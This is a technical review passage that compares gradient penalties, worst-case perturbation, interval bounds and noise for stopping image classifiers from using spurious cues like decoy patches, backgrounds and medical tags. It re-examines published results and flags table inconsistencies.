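The two methods never ran at the same strength on the digits, so the large gap between them doesn't show that the small-noise link fails. Heo and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and noise with σ from 0.03 to 2, so its variance was at most 4. In the earlier linear example with 392 region pixels and K = 10, where noise matches a penalty of λ = σ², a penalty of 1,000 leaves the region with 3.8% of the weight, while noise with σ = 2 leaves it with 91%, or 95% if the clean loss counts equally. Matching the strongest penalty would take a σ of about 32, or 45 with the clean loss. These figures are only a guide for a nonlinear network, but under cross-entropy, noise has even less effect once predictions become confident.

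Noise and worst-case perturbation also differ greatly at the same nominal size. Independent noise with σ = 2 moves the average of 392 pixels by only about 0.1, but a worst-case change of radius 2 can move every pixel by 2 in the same direction. We would expect noise to do this poorly if the network averaged it away.

The penalty also received extra tuning. For most methods, Heo and colleagues kept the weight decay that suited ordinary training, but for the penalty they tried four values. Even so, its score of 72.5% looks fragile. A separate table of results at different strengths gives these average accuracies for the penalty alone:

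| λ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 39.2% | 64.1% | 49.1% | 50.1% | 48.0% | 49.6% |

The entry for λ = 10 is almost certainly a copying error. Its average accuracy of 64.1%, worst-group accuracy of 28.1% and standard deviations of 0.1 are identical to the main table's figures for G-DRO, a method that uses group labels instead of masks. The headline 72.5% appears nowhere in the sweep. It may belong in this entry, because the row is in bold and the other methods' bold rows repeat their main results. If so, the penalty worked well at λ = 10 but much worse at 5 and 20. The 72.5% could also have come from a different weight decay.

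Whatever the correct entry is, accuracy hardly changed between λ = 20 and λ = 1,000. So a stronger penalty alone would probably not have come close to the 96.9% accuracy reached by combining the penalty with perturbation.

### Measured region gradients

Heo and colleagues also measured the length of the region gradient at the digit training images. The median was 0.0023 for the penalized model and 6.7, about 2,900 times as large, for the model trained on interval bounds. Yet the two models had similar accuracy on test images whose decoys pointed to the wrong digit. So a tiny region gradient at the training images gave the penalized model little or no advantage when the decoys changed.

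This result fits the argument that a model can be flat at the data and still depend on the region, but a simpler explanation is that the penalty shrank the network's response to everything, including the digit. Heo and colleagues also compared the gradient on the region with the gradient on the rest of the image. The ratio was 0.26 for the penalized model and 0.05 for the interval-bound model, which implies gradients on the rest of the image of roughly 0.009 and 130. A classifier picks the largest logit, however small the differences between logits are, so it can still use the decoy when its gradients are tiny. Relative to its response to the digit, the penalized model was about five times as sensitive to the decoy as the interval-bound model, even at the training images.

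Its errors therefore don't require a hidden step in the logits between the training decoys, and some may come from poor digit recognition. To tell these explanations apart, one could swap the decoys on training images and check whether the logits change by more than their slopes predict.

### How far the perturbation reaches

The same sweep gives clearer evidence about size. The next table shows average and worst-group accuracy on the digits for different radii of the worst-case search.

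| Radius | Search alone | Search with a penalty of λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 16.5 / 15.4 | 59.5 / 40.1 |
| 0.1 | 19.1 / 13.6 | 58.5 / 30.0 |
| 1 | 62.5 / 40.1 | 95.1 / 91.3 |
| 2 | 74.6 / 52.8 | 95.4 / 92.0 |
| 3 | 67.6 / 51.4 | 96.9 / 95.8 |
| 4 | 71.9 / 58.6 | 97.5 / 95.4 |
| 5 | 57.0 / 42.6 | 93.8 / 86.3 |

Without the penalty, a radius of 0.1 does little better than ordinary training, and a radius of 2 gives 74.6%. A larger radius includes decoys farther from the original, but it also penalizes any given slope more heavily, since the worst change within a small radius raises the loss roughly in proportion to the radius. The poor results at small radii could simply mean that the perturbation was too weak.

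In the last column, the penalty already acts on the slopes at the training images, yet widening the search from 0.1 to 1 still raises average accuracy from 58.5% to 95.1%. Raising λ from 20 to 1,000 without any perturbation had no such effect. Reaching distant decoys seems to matter more here than penalizing local slopes more heavily. Kinks, curvature or saturation could each explain this, and the sweep doesn't distinguish between them.

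The best radius is less certain. Without the penalty, the standard deviation of average accuracy was 5.6 points at radius 2 and 8.5 at radius 4. Heo and colleagues also don't give the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers every possible decoy. If they follow the usual normalization for MNIST, black and white are about 3.2 apart, and a radius of 3 covers nearly every possible decoy.

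In a test on the plants, Heo and colleagues instead varied the size of the change after training. They added Gaussian noise to the backgrounds at settings of 1, 10 and 30 (they don't say whether these are variances or standard deviations) and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Noise setting | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Worst-case search + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
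| 10 | 38.1% | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| 30 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 50.8% |

The penalized model is about a point behind the combined model at the lowest setting and 16 points behind at the highest. We would expect this pattern if the penalty controls the response only near the original backgrounds. The test is limited because a network can be sensitive to strong noise without having used the background as a cue. The table also has no row for worst-case search without the penalty.

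When training on the plants, by contrast, worst-case search gave similar accuracy at every radius from 0.03 to 5. But a change of 0.03 per value isn't necessarily small when the region is large. If the background fills half of a 224-by-224 colour image, changing every value by 0.03 moves the image a distance of about 8, five times as far as changing the corner patch of a 7 to that of a 3.

A large radius also doesn't guarantee that the search covers the region well. Heo and colleagues took photographs of harmless skin lesions that included a coloured patch and replaced the patch with its mean value. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the model trained by worst-case search, so that model still used the patch as evidence that a lesion was harmless. Accuracy fell less, from 98.5% to 81.6%, for the model trained with interval bounds, which cover every allowed change. This difference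 is in the expected direction, but the standard deviations after removal were 17.0 and 16.5 points, respectively.

### Penalizing gradients away from the data

Heo and colleagues also tried penalizing integrated gradients on the half-image digits, which gave an average accuracy of 26.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 17.6%, both far lower than with the ordinary penalty. A path from the usual blank baseline never changes the decoy alone, so this result doesn't show that measuring gradients away from the data is unhelpful. Combining the integrated-gradient penalty with worst-case search gave an average accuracy of 80.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.1%, better than the search alone.

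Ghitu and colleagues test this more directly with R4, which penalizes the largest region gradient near each image. For digits, they used the original corner patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

| Method | Corner-patch digits | Skin | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty (R3) | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
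| SmoothGrad penalty (Smooth-R3) | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 61.9 ± 24.5 |
| Interval bounds on outputs | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| Interval bounds + penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 (random samples) | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 (gradient search) | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 (certified bound) | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

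On the corner patches, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 improve on the ordinary penalty by about 4 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the penalty's results. Average accuracy rises only from 92.2% to 93.3% with Rand-R4 and 93.5% with Adv-R4. Either the penalized network had little extra dependence between the training patches, or the two methods didn't find it. Cert-R4 is clearly better, averaging 97.0%.

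However, Ghitu and colleagues trained Cert-R4 on these digits without weight decay. For the older methods and Adv-R4, accuracy on the digits fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but didn't change with the share of training images that had masks. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay may have done more than the penalties to remove the shortcut. The lack of change with fewer masks doesn't prove this, since Ross and colleagues found that a few masked images can redirect a whole network. But the sensitivity to weight decay does mean that the table compares combinations of penalty and smoothing, and it supports the view of Heo and colleagues that the penalty needs help from smoothing.

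The closest these experiments come to measuring curvature is a certified bound on how much the region gradient can vary near an image. On the corner-patch digits, the bound was 497 for ordinary training, 4.35 for the penalty and 0.93 for Cert-R4. The penalized network, which was also trained with weight decay, evidently had a gradient that varied much less than the ordinary network's. Still, if we treat the bound as a limit on the length of the change in gradient, 4.35 would allow a logit to change by about 7 when the patch for the digit 7 is replaced with the patch for the digit 3, even if the slope starts at zero. The corresponding figure for Cert-R4 is 1.5. These bounds can greatly overstate the true variation, and Cert-R4 trains on a bound of the same kind, so its low figure partly reflects a tighter calculation.

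The penalized model failed differently on the skin photographs. Its bound was only 0.0017 in the region and 0.002 elsewhere, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for ordinary training, and average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the penalized model had become insensitive to the whole image. Penalizing gradients throughout the region wouldn't fix this, because the gradients already hardly vary.

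Ghitu and colleagues probably calculated worst-group accuracy on the plants by averaging each group over the runs and then taking the lower mean. Rand-R4 has an average accuracy of 67.2 ± 8.2% there and a worst-group accuracy of 66.5 ± 29.2%. In any single run, the worst group can't do better than the average. If 66.5% were the mean of each run's worst result, the two classes would have to be almost equally accurate in nearly every run, and the worst-group figure couldn't vary so much more than the average. If the groups were averaged first, Rand-R4 favoured one class in some runs and the other class in others, and the worst class in a typical run was perhaps closer to 45% or 50%. Heo and colleagues averaged each run's worst result, so the two papers' worst-group figures aren't strictly comparable.

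Their digit results aren't comparable either. Interval bounds plus the penalty score 95.0% on the harder half-image decoys in one paper, which used three hidden layers of 512 units, and 88.1% on the easier corner patches in the other, which used one such layer. Architecture also matters for Cert-R4, whose accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers.

### Noise outside the object

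Singla and colleagues compared noise and the penalty on a much larger scale, training a ResNet-50 on a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured *core accuracy*, which is accuracy when noise with σ = 0.25 covers everything outside the core features, and *spurious accuracy*, with the noise on the core features instead. Robustness to noise raises both, so they also report *relative core sensitivity*. If a<sub>C</sub> and a<sub>S</sub> are the two accuracies and ā is their mean, it is

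$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

This is the gap between the accuracies as a share of the largest gap possible with the same mean. The results are averages of four runs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 2.0 | 0.62 ± 0.04 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7 ± 0.7 | 59.2 ± 6.4 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1 ± 0.1 | 54.4 ± 1.7 | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
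| Both | 75.0 ± 0.2 | 63.9 ± 2.9 | 0.76 ± 0.06 |

Training with noise helps more on average than the penalty, the reverse of the digit result. But the test uses the same kind of noise, which gives that method an advantage, and its results vary widely. Singla and colleagues may also have weakened the penalty by differentiating the loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes on confident, correct predictions.

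They also found that networks overfitted to the noise, which lowered accuracy on clean images. To counter this, they left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. This weakens the noise's effect, much as adding the clean loss does. The combination's better results therefore don't prove that noise and the penalty have different effects, since in a linear model their strengths add.

On their six-class subset, Heo and colleagues found that noise outside the core lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 87.5% with ordinary training, from 88.3% to 82.2% with the penalty, from 93.8% to 90.2% with worst-case search, and from 94.6% to 93.8% with both. The penalty thus reduced sensitivity to the surroundings but lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points, whereas it did not lower clean accuracy in the ResNet-50 experiment. The subset had only about 150 test images, so one image changes accuracy by about 0.7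 points.

### Medical tags and replaced backgrounds

Zhang, Williams and Toni tested the gradient penalty on deeper networks in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2024). The penalty stopped the networks from relying on corner patches in images of digits, as in the original experiments. The researchers also marked chest and knee X-rays with short text tags that revealed the diagnosis. A 121-layer network trained with the penalty still relied on the tags in the chest X-rays, as did penalized networks on the knee X-rays. Changing the tags lowered their accuracy considerably.

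The networks may be flat at the data but still dependent on the region, though the failure could also come from tuning or the choice of output. Zhang and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 1, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula also sums the model's outputs before differentiating. If those outputs are logits, the penalty is zero for a tag on a chest X-ray that raises one logit and lowers the other equally. If they are probabilities, they always sum to 1, so the penalty is always zero. The success on digits suggests that the code doesn't follow this formula, but the formula still leaves the cause of the failure uncertain.

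In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues compared gradient penalties with replacing an object's surroundings. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and used one of three features as a cue to the label: a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Training on extra copies with the surroundings replaced raised accuracy on images with random cues by up to 4.8 points on average. Methods that constrain gradients raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they moved up to 14 points more of the measured importance onto the object.

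Here, too, a better-looking gradient didn't guarantee better behaviour. But the penalty in this comparison acts only on the region's *share* of the total gradient, so the result provides little evidence about the original penalty. Dembinsky and colleagues tested strengths only from 0.05 to 1, though they report that small values already shifted the gradients and larger ones added little. They chose the best strength for each method by its accuracy on images with random cues, which isn't possible without such images.

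Replacement worked best for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the object and so remains in the altered copies. The gradient-based methods performed closer to replacement on the tint, though their gains were small and inconsistent.
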